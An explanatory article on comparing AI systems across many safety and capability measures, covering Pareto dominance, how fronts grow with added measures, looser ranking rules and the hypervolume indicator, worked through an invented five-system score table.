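# Summarising AI systems across many safety and capability measures

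## What does it mean for one AI system to beat another on many measures?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how safely they do it. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run the tests, and a single system may go through dozens. Some tests measure capability, such as how often the system completes a programming task. Others measure safety, such as how often it refuses to help with a crime, or practical matters like price and speed. The results go in a table with one row per system and one column per measure. A measure is any single quantity on which the systems receive a score. Such a table can have many columns. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) ranks 18 language models on 20 "pillars" of safety alone.

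Somebody then has to read the table and say where a system stands. Much of the vocabulary for doing so comes from multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics and computer science that deals with conflicting goals, as when a car buyer wants high quality and a low price. Its researchers call a measure an "objective", while people in machine learning call it a "metric".

The following table is invented. It has five systems and five measures, with scores from 0 to 1, higher being better.

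| System | 1. Task success | 2. Refusal of harmful requests | 3. Answering of harmless requests | 4. Truthfulness | 5. Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A system's row is its score vector, the list of its scores on all measures in a fixed order. Most of the comparisons below leave out cost, and without it A's score vector is (0.90, 0.60, 0.80, 0.70).

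Every measure also needs a direction, which specifies whether high or low values are good. Published tables differ on this. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, lower values indicate safer models, so anyone comparing its columns with success rates must first reverse one or the other. A rate can be reversed by subtracting it from 1. If evaluators had recorded how often A complies with harmful requests, they would have written 0.40, and 1 − 0.40 gives the 0.60 in the table. Some quantities have no usable direction. An overall refusal rate is one example, because refusing is good when the user wants a weapon and bad when the user wants a recipe. The example therefore splits refusal into measures 2 and 3, which each have a clear direction.

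### Dominance

If systems x and y have scores x₁ to xₘ and y₁ to yₘ on m measures, x *weakly dominates* y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every measure i. It *dominates* y, a relation also called Pareto dominance, when in addition xⱼ > yⱼ on at least one measure j. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives both definitions. Two systems with identical scores weakly dominate each other, but neither dominates the other.

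B dominates E on measures 1 to 4, scoring 0.70 against 0.65, 0.90 against 0.75, 0.60 against 0.55 and 0.80 against 0.70. C also dominates E, and these are the only two cases among the ten possible pairs. Such results are useful because they hold for every user who wants more of each measure. Someone who cares mostly about truthfulness and someone who cares mostly about task success will often disagree, but neither has a reason to choose E over B unless they consider something outside the four measures.

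Clear cases also occur in real results. *JIT-Agent* (2026) compares harnesses, the software around a language model that gives it tools and manages its steps. On the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) DeepSearchQA, the paper's own harness, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 85.1 at a cost of $0.066 per case. The strongest fixed harness scored 4.7 points less and cost $0.131. On a second benchmark, AgentIF, with the model Qwen3.6-Flash, the new harness scored 58.3 and cost $0.078. The best score of any fixed harness was 55.4 and the cheapest cost $0.170, so the new harness dominated all of them on score and cost.

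Dominance depends only on the order of the systems on each measure, so the measures don't need a common unit, and nobody has to decide how many points of truthfulness equal a dollar. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, apply this to data from "arenas", websites where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. They replace each model's unknown quality on a measure with its average chance of winning against the other models. They prove that the same models remain undominated, because the order on every measure stays the same.

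Definitions of dominance differ in how they treat ties. On task success and truthfulness alone, A scores (0.90, 0.70) and E scores (0.65, 0.70), so A dominates E by the ordinary definition. Shan and colleagues require one model to be better on *every* measure, so under their definition the tie on truthfulness keeps E on the list. They reason that a user who cares only about the tied measure has no performance ground for dropping either model, and may choose by price or availability. Price could favour E in this example, since E scores 0.90 on low cost and A scores 0.30. The stricter definition also helps their procedure, which collects human judgements until it can certify which models belong on the list and may never be able to stop if there is an exact tie. They call their relation "strict" dominance, but Allmendinger and colleagues mention "strict" as another name for the ordinary one,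 so readers cannot tell from the word alone which definition is meant. Here "dominates" always has the ordinary meaning.

### Incomparable systems and the Pareto front

System A might beat system B on task success and on answering harmless requests, while B beats A on refusing harmful requests and on truthfulness. The two systems are then incomparable, or "mutually non-dominating" in the wording of *Visualising Evolution History in Multi- and Many-Objective Optimisation* (2020).

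Treating incomparable systems as equals leads to a contradiction. B and D are incomparable, and so are D and E. If incomparable systems were tied, B and E would have to tie as well, yet B beats E on all four measures. Dominance gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Ranking the rest requires a judgement about which measures matter more.

Counting wins does not settle which system is better, either. C is better than D on three of the four measures, by 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, but does not dominate it because D answers more harmless requests. Dominance leaves open whether D's one advantage should outweigh C's three.

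A system is non-dominated if no other system in the comparison dominates it. On measures 1 to 4, A, B, C and D are non-dominated, and their score vectors make up the Pareto front, also called the Pareto frontier. The term can also refer to a theoretical front, made up of the best trade-offs anyone could attain, including those of systems nobody has built. For AI systems, only the observed front is available, and it depends on which systems and measures are compared. If low cost is added as a measure, E scores best on it, so E is no longer dominated and all five systems are on the front.

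The front narrows some real lists much more than others. Using their more demanding test on three collections of arena votes, Shan and colleagues found 3 of 35 models on the front with five measures, 3 of 12 with eight and 5 of 8 with nine. Safety tables can be just as divided at the top. *DeepSight* (2026) evaluates 14 models for severe risks and finds that none comes first on more than two measures, with the first places spread over eight models. The paper describes this as no single model "dominating" across all dimensions. This means that no model is best at everything, but some models may still dominate others, as B and C both dominate E without either of them leading on every measure.

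Two further points mark the edges of the front. The ideal point combines the best score on each measure, taken from A, B, D and B respectively, which gives (0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80). No system in the table reaches it, and one that did would dominate all the others. The nadir point combines the worst score on each measure among the non-dominated systems, which gives (0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60). E's 0.55 for answering harmless requests does not count because E is not on the front.

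Both points depend on which systems are compared. Removing D lowers the ideal score for answering harmless requests to 0.80 and changes the nadir to (0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70), even though the remaining systems have not changed. This matters when someone uses these points as the ends of a scale.

### Why "many" usually means more than three

Problems with more than three objectives have been called "many-objective" since the early 2000s. In *Evolutionary many-objective optimization*, Ishibuchi, Tsukamoto and Nojima (2008) give three reasons for treating them as a separate class when using evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by repeatedly varying and selecting from a population of candidates. First, as the number of objectives grows, almost every candidate becomes non-dominated, so selection by dominance no longer guides the search. Second, the number of points needed to cover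 the whole front grows exponentially, into the thousands. Third, people can no longer see the candidates on a plot, which makes the final choice hard.

The cutoff at three measures owes much to the limits of plotting and the record of older algorithms. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, note that scatter plots work well for two objectives and become impossible at four. Chand and Wagner (2015), in *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization*, write that the established algorithms had proved effective on problems with two and three objectives. But the definition of dominance is the same for four measures as for three. Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the evolutionary optimisation of many conflicting objectives*, found that the range of settings in which such an algorithm works well shrank as they added objectives, which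 suggests a gradual decline more than a sudden one.

Two problems with using many measures still apply when the table of AI systems is finished. One system is rarely at least as good as another on every measure, so this kind of comparison rules out few systems, and the results are hard to plot. A handful of safety measures is enough to cause both problems, even before anyone adds capability or price. The difficulty of guiding a search doesn't matter here because the systems to compare are already in the table.

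### One point or a set of points

Each row of the example is a system with fixed settings, so it is one point. Many real products have adjustable settings, and each setting gives its own score vector. A user can often choose the reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers, and a developer can move the threshold at which a model refuses. Suppose A also had a cautious setting with scores of (0.90, 0.75, 0.65, 0.70). In that setting, it would refuse more harmful requests than the original A but answer fewer harmless ones, so the two would be incomparable. The product "A" would then be a set of two points.

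Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compare real systems this way in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested AI agents (models that act through tools) on nine benchmarks and plotted accuracy against cost, with the low-effort and high-effort versions of a model as separate points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. One also can't predict where a setting's point will fall from its name. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a computer, found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview was slower at low effort on the benchmark OSWorld because it needed more calls to finish a task. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final step up to high effort raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, time by 49% and cost by 72%. Strictly speaking, the two settings are incomparable because 0.2 points is still a gain, but few users would hesitate to choose the faster, cheaper one.

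A common mistake is to take the best value in each column from whichever setting produced it. For the adjustable A, that would give (0.90, 0.75, 0.80, 0.70), which no user can get because it combines the cautious setting's refusals with the original setting's answers.

Averaging the scores of two systems is legitimate if someone really does split the work between them. Kapoor and colleagues note that sending 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another gives a score and a cost in between, and they include such mixtures when they draw their fronts. Sending half of all requests to A and half to B would give (0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.75) on average. C matches that on three measures and refuses more harmful requests, so C dominates the mixture even though it dominates neither A nor B.

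A developer's range of models is also a set, as are all the systems released in a year. Comparing sets requires a separate relation. Li and colleagues describe one called "better". Set P is better than set Q if, for every member of Q, some member of P weakly dominates it, and at least one member of P is not weakly dominated by any member of Q. By this rule {A, B} is better than {A, E}, because A weakly dominates itself, B weakly dominates E, and neither A nor E weakly dominates B. Neither {A, B} nor {C, D} is better than the other, and the same is true of most pairs of sets.

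An indicator is a rule that rates the quality of a set of score vectors with one number, so that any two sets can be ranked. The best known is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates. *Dominance Move calculation using a MIP approach* (2020) cites a survey that lists 100 indicators. Optimisation researchers built most of them to judge the output of search algorithms, which is a set. In *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022) give this as a reason why fair comparison is harder there than with single solutions. According to Li and colleagues, people usually care how close a set lies to the true front, how wide a region it covers, how evenly its points lie and how many non-dominated points it has. Indicators were not designed to rank individual AI systems, and of these four properties only closeness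 is meaningful for a single fixed system.

Simpler statistics on sets can also mislead, as Li and colleagues warn. Suppose a developer sells C and then adds the cheap model E. Judged on all five measures together, the range {C, E} is better than {C} alone, because customers can still buy C but now have the option of E. Yet the developer's average score falls on four of the five measures.

### Choosing, tracking progress, and checking acceptability

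People want different things from a table of scores. A buyer has to choose one system. An observer wants to know whether the field has advanced. A regulator, or a developer before a release, must decide whether a given system is acceptable.

A buyer can use the front as a shortlist. It rules out E on measures 1 to 4, and the buyer must choose among the remaining systems based on their own needs. The same holds when cost is one of the measures. On one scientific benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, with o4-mini about five times cheaper, so either can be a sensible purchase. The gaps between shortlisted systems may also be less certain than they look. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) examined a software benchmark where one run cost $34.16 and the leader cost $170.78. The leader was 14.6 percentage points ahead, but there were still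 too few tasks available to separate the two on accuracy. The buyer needs a ranking of single systems that reflects a particular use and budget.

Progress in the field is measured over the whole set of available systems, so it can show that more has become possible without showing which system to use. Suppose that A, B, C and E already exist and D arrives last. The best score for answering harmless requests rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so the enlarged set is better than the old one in the sense just defined, but a buyer who needs task success will still use A. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) takes this view of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, drawing one front of quality and cost for all of them together. The paper corrects for noise, because pooling results across models and runs can make the attainable performance look too good, and it states that the front is not a plan for deployment.

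Whether a system is acceptable depends only on how it scores against a requirement, not on the rest of the table. If a system must refuse harmful requests at a rate of at least 0.75, B, C and E pass, while A and D fail. E is therefore acceptable even though it is the only system that others dominate, and half of the front is unacceptable. If every system on the market had scored below 0.75, even the leader would have failed. Li and colleagues give a parallel from software engineering, where a product's correctness comes before its price and features. Researchers who combined all of these on equal terms in a general indicator risked recommending invalid products that did well on everything else.

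An acceptability check also works only if one of the measures covers the harm in question. Kapoor and colleagues observe that tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. Later calculations on the scores cannot recover that difference.

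## Why does Pareto comparison separate fewer systems as measures are added?

One system dominates another only if it does at least as well on every measure, so each added measure is another on which the weaker system might do better. In the invented table, A, B and C are non-dominated on task success and refusal of harmful requests, while B and C both dominate D and E. Adding the answering of harmless requests makes D non-dominated, because D has the best score on that measure. Adding truthfulness changes nothing, and then adding low cost makes E non-dominated, so all five systems are.

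If no two systems tie on any measure, a system on the Pareto front stays there when evaluators add a measure. A non-dominated system x beats every other system y on at least one measure, since otherwise y would win on all of them and dominate x. Adding a measure doesn't change that result, so y still cannot dominate x. A system can leave the front only when there are ties. For example, A and E tie on truthfulness, so neither dominates the other on that measure alone, but adding task success would remove E.

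Without ties, adding a measure can only enlarge the Pareto front or leave it unchanged. A developer whose model trails on the usual measures can put it on the front by proposing one more measure on which it leads.

### How fast the front fills up

The simplest model assumes that scores on different measures are independent and never tie. Each of two systems, x and y, then has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher on any one measure. The chance that x scores higher on all m measures is 1/2^m, and y has the same chance, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × 1/2^m = 1/2^(m−1), as Allmendinger and colleagues derive. With ten measures, this probability is 1/512. A table of 20 systems contains 190 pairs, so the expected number of pairs showing dominance is only 0.37.

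How many systems remain on the front is a separate calculation, because one system can dominate several others. Researchers have worked on it for decades, an early treatment being *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors* (Bentley, Kung and colleagues, 1978). Write F(n, m) for the expected number of non-dominated systems among n systems on m independent measures. On a single measure only the top system is non-dominated, so F(n, 1) = 1. For more measures, sort the systems by the last one, best first. The system in position j can only lose to the j − 1 systems above it, since it beats all those below on the last measure. It is therefore on the front exactly when it is non-dominated among the first j systems on the other m − 1 measures. Those j systems have F(j, m−1) non-dominated members on average, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance is F(j, m−1)/j. Adding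 up the positions gives

F(n, m) = F(1, m−1)/1 + F(2, m−1)/2 + … + F(n, m−1)/n.

For two measures this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 3.6 for 20 systems. The table below shows the results alongside the invented example.

| Measures | Chance that one of two systems dominates | Expected front, 5 systems | Front in the example | Expected front, 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.3 | 3 | 3.6 |
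| 3 | 1/4 | 3.3 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4.1 | 4 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 4.5 | 5 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 5.0 | – | 19.7 |

Adding systems restores some of the separation. On four independent measures, an average of 11.0 out of 20 systems (55%) are non-dominated, compared with about 77 out of 1,024 (7.5%). Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, quote the general law that, for a fixed number of measures m, the expected number of non-dominated systems among n grows like (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. This law describes very long lists. For 20 systems and five measures it gives 3.4, far below the 14.2 from the recurrence, so it is a poor guide to tables of the usual size.

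Their own theorem puts the point at which dominance disappears near m = (2/ln 2) × ln n, or twice the base-2 logarithm of n. A long list contains many dominated systems when the number of measures is well below this threshold, and almost certainly none when it is well above. The pair calculation explains why. There are about n² ways to pick a system and a possible dominator, each with a 1/2^m chance of dominance, so the expected number of dominating pairs falls to about one when 2^m = n². The threshold is about 8.6 measures for 20 systems and about 20 for 1,000 systems, so doubling the length of the list makes up for only two extra measures. The theorem holds in the limit of long lists, but the 19.7 in the table agrees with it well enough.

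The same recurrence also applies to systems released one after another. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) counts "records", points that no earlier point dominates. With independent measures, the number of records has the same distribution as the size of a front with one more measure, because the order of arrival acts as an extra column. If 20 equally promising systems came out in sequence and were scored on four independent measures, an average of 14.2 would be on the front when released, but only 11.0 would still be on it once all 20 were out. Most developers could therefore truthfully announce at launch that their model is "on the Pareto frontier", even if the field were making no progress.

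Allmendinger and colleagues tested the theory on NK-landscapes, artificial problems that can have any number of objectives. Each solution was a string of ten yes-or-no choices, which makes 1,024 solutions. For every objective, each choice contributed a random amount between 0 and 1, and the solution's score was the average of its ten contributions. Across 30 random instances, under 5% of solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and over 99% with twenty. The recurrence gives about 40% for 1,024 systems and seven measures, but it assumes independent systems, and these solutions all reuse the same ten choices.

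Small random samples matched the recurrence more closely. Among ten solutions drawn at random, about 30% were non-dominated with two objectives (the recurrence gives 29%), 50% with three (51%), over 70% with four (69%) and over 90% with six (89%). With twelve or more objectives, the share stayed above 90% in samples of up to a thousand solutions.

### Why correlated measures behave differently

Real measures are seldom independent. If two measures always rank the systems in the same order, the second adds no systems to the Pareto front. Two measures that rank them in opposite orders make every system non-dominated. The invented table contains milder cases of both. Refusal of harmful requests and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.68, and B dominates all the other systems on these two measures. Task success and low cost have a correlation of −0.78, and every system except D is non-dominated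 on them. If two measures were independent, an average of 2.3 systems would be non-dominated.

When there are many measures, positive correlation between them can greatly raise the chance that one system dominates another. Suppose the gap between two systems on each measure is the sum of a general gap, shared by all measures, and a gap specific to that measure. Let all these gaps be independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero, which gives any two measures a correlation of 0.5. System x then scores better on every measure if the general gap in its favour exceeds every specific gap against it. With m measures, this requires the general gap to be the largest of m + 1 independent draws from the same curve, which has probability 1/(m + 1). The same holds for y, so one of the two dominates with probability 2/(m + 1). For ten measures that is 18%, compared with 0.2% if the measures were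 independent.

Negative correlation between measures leaves more systems on the Pareto front, as when systems have a limited budget to spread over their scores. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies points scattered evenly over the region where no score is negative and the scores sum to at most 1. For n points and m measures, the expected number of records grows like n^(1−1/m). With independent measures it grows only like a power of log n, which is much slower when n is large. Even with 20 systems and two measures, the budget model leaves about 7.0 systems on the front, roughly double the 3.6 under independence.

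Allmendinger and colleagues held the level of correlation constant in their experiments, so their percentages carry over to AI tables no better than the recurrence does. For the largest collection of arena votes that Shan and colleagues analysed, with 35 models and five measures, the recurrence predicts a front of 21.5 models, but they found 3. The fronts of the two smaller collections were also well below its predictions. A plausible explanation is that people who like a model's answers in one respect tend to like them in others, although separate evidence is needed on how strongly AI measures overlap. The recurrence assumes independent measures, so it is useful as a benchmark. A front much smaller than it predicts suggests that the measures agree, and a larger one suggests trade-offs.

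### Looser comparisons that still avoid weights

To shorten the list without deciding how much each measure matters, evaluators can loosen the definition of dominance, for example by ignoring small losses. Under ε-dominance (epsilon-dominance), x covers y if xᵢ + ε ≥ yᵢ on every measure i, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 0.10 on measures 1 to 4, C covers A, B and E. But B also covers C, and A covers D, so deleting every covered system would leave none. Evaluators can instead keep a small set of systems that covers the rest, but {A, B}, {A, C} and {C, D} all do this, and the margin gives no reason to prefer one of them.

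A stricter version removes y only if x is not more than 0.10 worse on any measure and is more than 0.10 better on at least one, so two systems can no longer remove each other. C now removes A and E, and A removes D, which leaves B and C. But C does not remove D, because D scores 0.20 higher on answering harmless requests. D is excluded because of A, which is itself excluded. This cannot happen under ordinary dominance, since any system that dominates A also dominates every system that A dominates.

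The size of the margin also has to be chosen, and a loss of 0.10 may be trivial for task success but serious for refusing harmful requests. Choosing a separate margin for each measure brings back some of the judgement that Pareto comparison was supposed to avoid. Margins also don't help much when there are many measures. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.10 raises the chance that x counts as at least as good as y on one measure from 50% to about 60%. The chance that it does so on all of ten independent measures is only 0.6%.

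A more radical change is to count wins. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2007) describes a relation called "favour", which ranks x above y if x is better than y on more measures than it is worse. On measures 1 to 4, A, B and C draw two to two with one another, and D loses three to one to each of B, C and E. Adding low cost as a measure breaks the draws. B then beats every other system, while A, the best at task success, loses to B, C and D.

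This rule ignores the size of differences, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.50. Its result also depends on how finely evaluators divide the qualities they test. Replacing one truthfulness test with two similar ones turns the draw between A and B on measures 1 to 4 into a three-to-two win for B. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which each system beats the next and the last beats the first. The published method then gives every system in the cycle the same rank. Corne and Knowles generated 1,000 random populations of 50 candidates for each of several numbers of objectives, starting at five. Favour rarely separated the candidates at all, and did so even less often as objectives were added.

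Average rank avoids the circles by giving each system a number. Evaluators rank the systems on every measure and average the ranks. On measures 1 to 4, B and C tie for first at 2.25, followed by A at 2.88, D at 3.75 and E at 3.88 (A and E share the ranks 3 and 4 on truthfulness). A system that dominates another always has the better average. Corne and Knowles prove that the resulting order is the same as the order by total wins minus total losses, summed over all measures and opponents. So average rank also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and the order of two systems can again depend on which other systems are included. If a weak new system scored 0.75 on task success and came last on everything else, it would push B down one place on task success but leave C's ranks unchanged. C would then lead, although neither B's nor C's scores had changed. Average rank also gives every measure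 equal weight, even though evaluators don't state any weights.

They also tested k-optimality, which ranks a system by the smallest number of measures, k, for which it is non-dominated on *every* selection of k measures. A, B and C are non-dominated on every selection of three from the four measures, but B dominates D when answering harmless requests is left out. The method therefore favours all-rounders over systems that are non-dominated only because of a single strength, and it ranks D lower even if a user needs D's strength. It can produce at most m − 1 different ranks. Checking all the selections also takes so much computing that Corne and Knowles considered the method unusable beyond about 20 objectives.

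They compared these rankings inside a simple evolutionary algorithm, which used each ranking to pick the candidates to vary next. This experiment tests whether a ranking helps a search, so the results are weak evidence about which system a buyer should choose. One set of problems asked for short routes through 30 cities, with a separate table of distances for each objective. The other asked for schedules of 30 jobs that kept several customers from waiting. The researchers used 5, 10, 15 and 20 objectives and five levels of correlation, ran every combination 20 times, and included random selection as a baseline.

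On the route problems with 5, 10 or 15 objectives, average rank, applied only to the non-dominated candidates, beat every other method at every level of correlation. K-optimality usually came second. Favour did fairly well with five objectives but worse than random selection with ten. Summing rescaled scores did worse than random selection in many settings, and Corne and Knowles suggest that a sum draws the search towards compromises in the middle of the front. With 20 objectives and the strongest negative correlation, random selection beat average rank too. The scheduling problems, whose objectives mostly conflicted more, produced similar failures with 15 and 20 objectives, in which no ranking method beat random selection.

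## What does hypervolume say about a system or a group of systems?

Hypervolume is the size of the region that one or more systems dominate. It is easiest to picture with two measures, such as task success on a chart's horizontal axis and refusal of harmful requests on its vertical axis. System A is at (0.90, 0.60). It dominates the region below and to the left of that point, which contains every possible score vector that is no better than A on either measure. This region has no lower edge of its own, so evaluators choose a reference point to bound it. With the reference point at (0, 0), A's region is a rectangle with an area of 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

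Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, give a formal definition for any number of measures. They treat low scores as good. With high scores good, the hypervolume of a set S with reference point r is

H(S) = Λ({q : q ≥ r, and p ≥ q for some p in S}).

Here q is any possible score vector, ≥ must hold on every measure, and Λ is the Lebesgue measure (area with two measures, volume with three, and the equivalent with more). Each system spans a box from r to its score vector, and H(S) is the size of the region the boxes cover, counting overlaps once.

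On measures 1 and 2, A's box has an area of 0.54. C reaches 0.80 on both measures, but A already covers C's box up to a height of 0.60, so C adds only a strip 0.80 wide and 0.20 high, or 0.16. B reaches a height of 0.90 and adds a strip 0.70 wide and 0.10 high, or 0.07. Together the three cover 0.77 of a possible 1. D and E add nothing because their boxes lie inside C's.

### What each system adds to the group

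A system's contribution is the hypervolume the group would lose without it. Only A covers the strip beyond C's task success, which is 0.10 wide and 0.60 high, so A contributes 0.06. B contributes 0.07, the area at the top that only B covers. C contributes only the corner between the other two, which is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The table compares each system's contribution with its hypervolume alone, on two measures and on four, using a reference point of zero in every case.

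| System | Alone, measures 1–2 | Contribution, measures 1–2 | Alone, measures 1–4 | Contribution, measures 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.302 | 0.046 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.336 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.42 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.029 |
| E | 0.49 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |

C has the best average across four measures and ties with B for the best average across two. Measured alone, it also has the largest hypervolume in both cases. But it contributes less to the group's hypervolume than any other system on the front. C is a compromise between A and B, which together already cover most of the region it dominates. If A left the market, C's contribution on two measures would rise from 0.02 to 0.08 without any change in C.

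A system's contribution therefore shows how much it extends the available range, but it is a poor guide to which system to buy. It is also easy to distort. If C's developer releases a slightly weaker sister model that scores 0.79 on both measures, the new model contributes nothing because C dominates it. However, it covers most of the area that only C covered before, so C's contribution falls from 0.02 to 0.0029.

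Hypervolume can be useful in training. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a generative model to raise the expected hypervolume of a group of its samples. A sample that repeats what others already cover adds little hypervolume, which pushes the model towards varied trade-offs.

### Why hypervolume became the standard indicator

Zitzler and Thiele (1998), in *Multiobjective optimization using evolutionary algorithms*, introduced hypervolume to compare search algorithms. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, it was first called the "size of the space covered", and other authors have called it the S-metric. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, complained that the few existing comparisons of such algorithms were mostly qualitative, and they compared four algorithms quantitatively. Researchers soon began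 using hypervolume within the algorithms themselves to decide which candidates to keep.

Hypervolume's main attraction is that it is Pareto-compliant, meaning that a set that is better by dominance always gets the higher value. Suppose set P is better than set Q in the sense that Li and colleagues describe. Each member of Q is then weakly dominated by some member of P, so P's region contains all of Q's. P also has at least one member, p, that no member of Q weakly dominates. Every member of Q therefore scores lower than p on some measure, so a small box just below p lies outside Q's region. P's region includes that box, so its hypervolume is strictly larger, provided that p is above the reference point on every measure.

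Averages lack this property, and most of them fell when the developer added E to C. On the same five measures, the hypervolume of the developer's range rises from 0.134 to 0.228. Guerreiro and colleagues write that only indicators based on hypervolume have this strict property. They see hypervolume's main drawback as the amount of computation it needs, which grows steeply with the number of measures.

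A larger hypervolume does not guarantee that a set is better by dominance. On measures 1 and 2, {A, B} covers 0.75 and {C} covers 0.64, yet neither set is better by dominance. A buyer who needs at least 0.75 on both measures can use C but not A or B. When sets are incomparable, as is usual with many measures, their order by hypervolume depends on the geometry of the boxes and the reference point.

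### For one system, hypervolume is a product

A single system has only one box, so nothing overlaps. If its scores are x₁ to xₘ and the reference point is (r₁, …, rₘ), its hypervolume is

H = (x₁ − r₁) × (x₂ − r₂) × … × (xₘ − rₘ),

as long as every difference is positive, and zero otherwise. The last condition matters in practice, since a spreadsheet that simply multiplied the differences would turn two shortfalls into a gain.

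On measures 1 to 4 with a reference point of zero, A scores 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.3024. B has the same four numbers in a different order and also scores 0.3024, while C scores 0.336. Moving the reference point on a single measure can break the tie in favour of either A or B.

| Reference point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3024 | 0.3024 | 0.3360 |
| (0, 0.55, 0, 0) | 0.0252 | 0.1176 | 0.1050 |
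| (0.65, 0, 0, 0) | 0.0840 | 0.0216 | 0.0630 |

With the second reference point, refusal scores count only above 0.55. A exceeds that level by 0.05 and B by 0.35, so B's hypervolume is almost five times A's. The third reference point sets a similar threshold for task success, and A's hypervolume is then almost four times B's. C has the largest hypervolume only with the first reference point.

The reference point implicitly weights the measures, though many papers put it in an appendix. With a reference point of zero, A could gain 0.01 in refusals, lose about 0.015 in task success and keep the same hypervolume. With the refusal reference at 0.55, the same gain would make up for a loss of 0.15, ten times as much. The further a score lies above its reference, the smaller the loss on another measure that an extra point can offset.

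If the reference point moves very far below all the scores, the differences in each product become almost equal in relative terms, and ranking by hypervolume approaches ranking by plain average. *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks* (2016) shows that in training, where the quantities are losses (errors to reduce), changing the reference point can make the gap between maximising the hypervolume and minimising the mean loss as small as desired.

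The opposite extreme is a reference point close to the scores. A system at or below it on even one measure has a hypervolume of zero, however good it is on the others. If the task success reference were 0.70, B and E would both get zero, although B dominates E. Pareto compliance fails in this case because neither system is above the reference point on every measure.

Economists use a similar product for bargaining. In John Nash's model, each party has a fallback, which is the result it gets if talks fail. The solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) apply this product to decisions in which several parties each have their own objectives, in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*. They object to averaging the parties' hypervolumes, since a large benefit to one party can hide a very small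 one to another. The comparison with bargaining suggests checking whether a reference point's scores describe a real fallback, such as the system already in use, though this is a demanding test.

A product of scores below 1 also shrinks as evaluators add measures. A system that scores 0.80 on everything has a hypervolume of 0.64 on two measures, 0.41 on four and 0.11 on ten. Values from tables with different numbers of measures are therefore not comparable. Adding measures also widens the relative gap between systems. The hypervolume of a system that scores 0.90 on everything is 1.27 times as large as the first system's on two measures and 3.2 times as large on ten. The maximum is not always 1 either. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) uses five objectives scaled from 0 to 1, where lower is better, with a reference of 1.1 on each, and reports an upper bound of about 1.611.

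### Published advice on the reference point

*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) describes the reference point as a crucial parameter whose impact is hard to understand. The usual advice is to place it slightly beyond the nadir point, which combines the worst score on each objective among the points on the front. Researchers often rescale each objective so that the ideal point is at 0 and the nadir point is at 1, then set the reference point to 1.1 on every objective.

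Pang and Ishibuchi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain why no single reference point setting suits every case. Moving the reference point away from the front increases the contributions of points at the front's edges. In the example, A's contribution on measures 1 and 2 is 0.10 times its height above the reference point, so it grows from 0.06 to 0.16 if the reference point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). C's contribution stays at 0.02 because A and B bound the area it adds. A distant reference point thus favours sets with many extreme points, and a close one favours sets with many points in the middle.

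How much this matters depends on the shape of the front. On a "triangular" front with three objectives, each corner is worst on one objective and best on the other two. Pang and Ishibuchi report that the most favourable arrangement of points covers this whole front whether the reference point is at 1.1 or 2. On an "inverted triangular" front, each corner is best on one objective and worst on the others, as with a group of narrow specialists. With three objectives, a reference point at 1.1 gives good coverage of this front, but at 2 many of the points move to the boundary. With five objectives, 1.1 is too close and 2 seems to work better. They consider the inverted shape more realistic.

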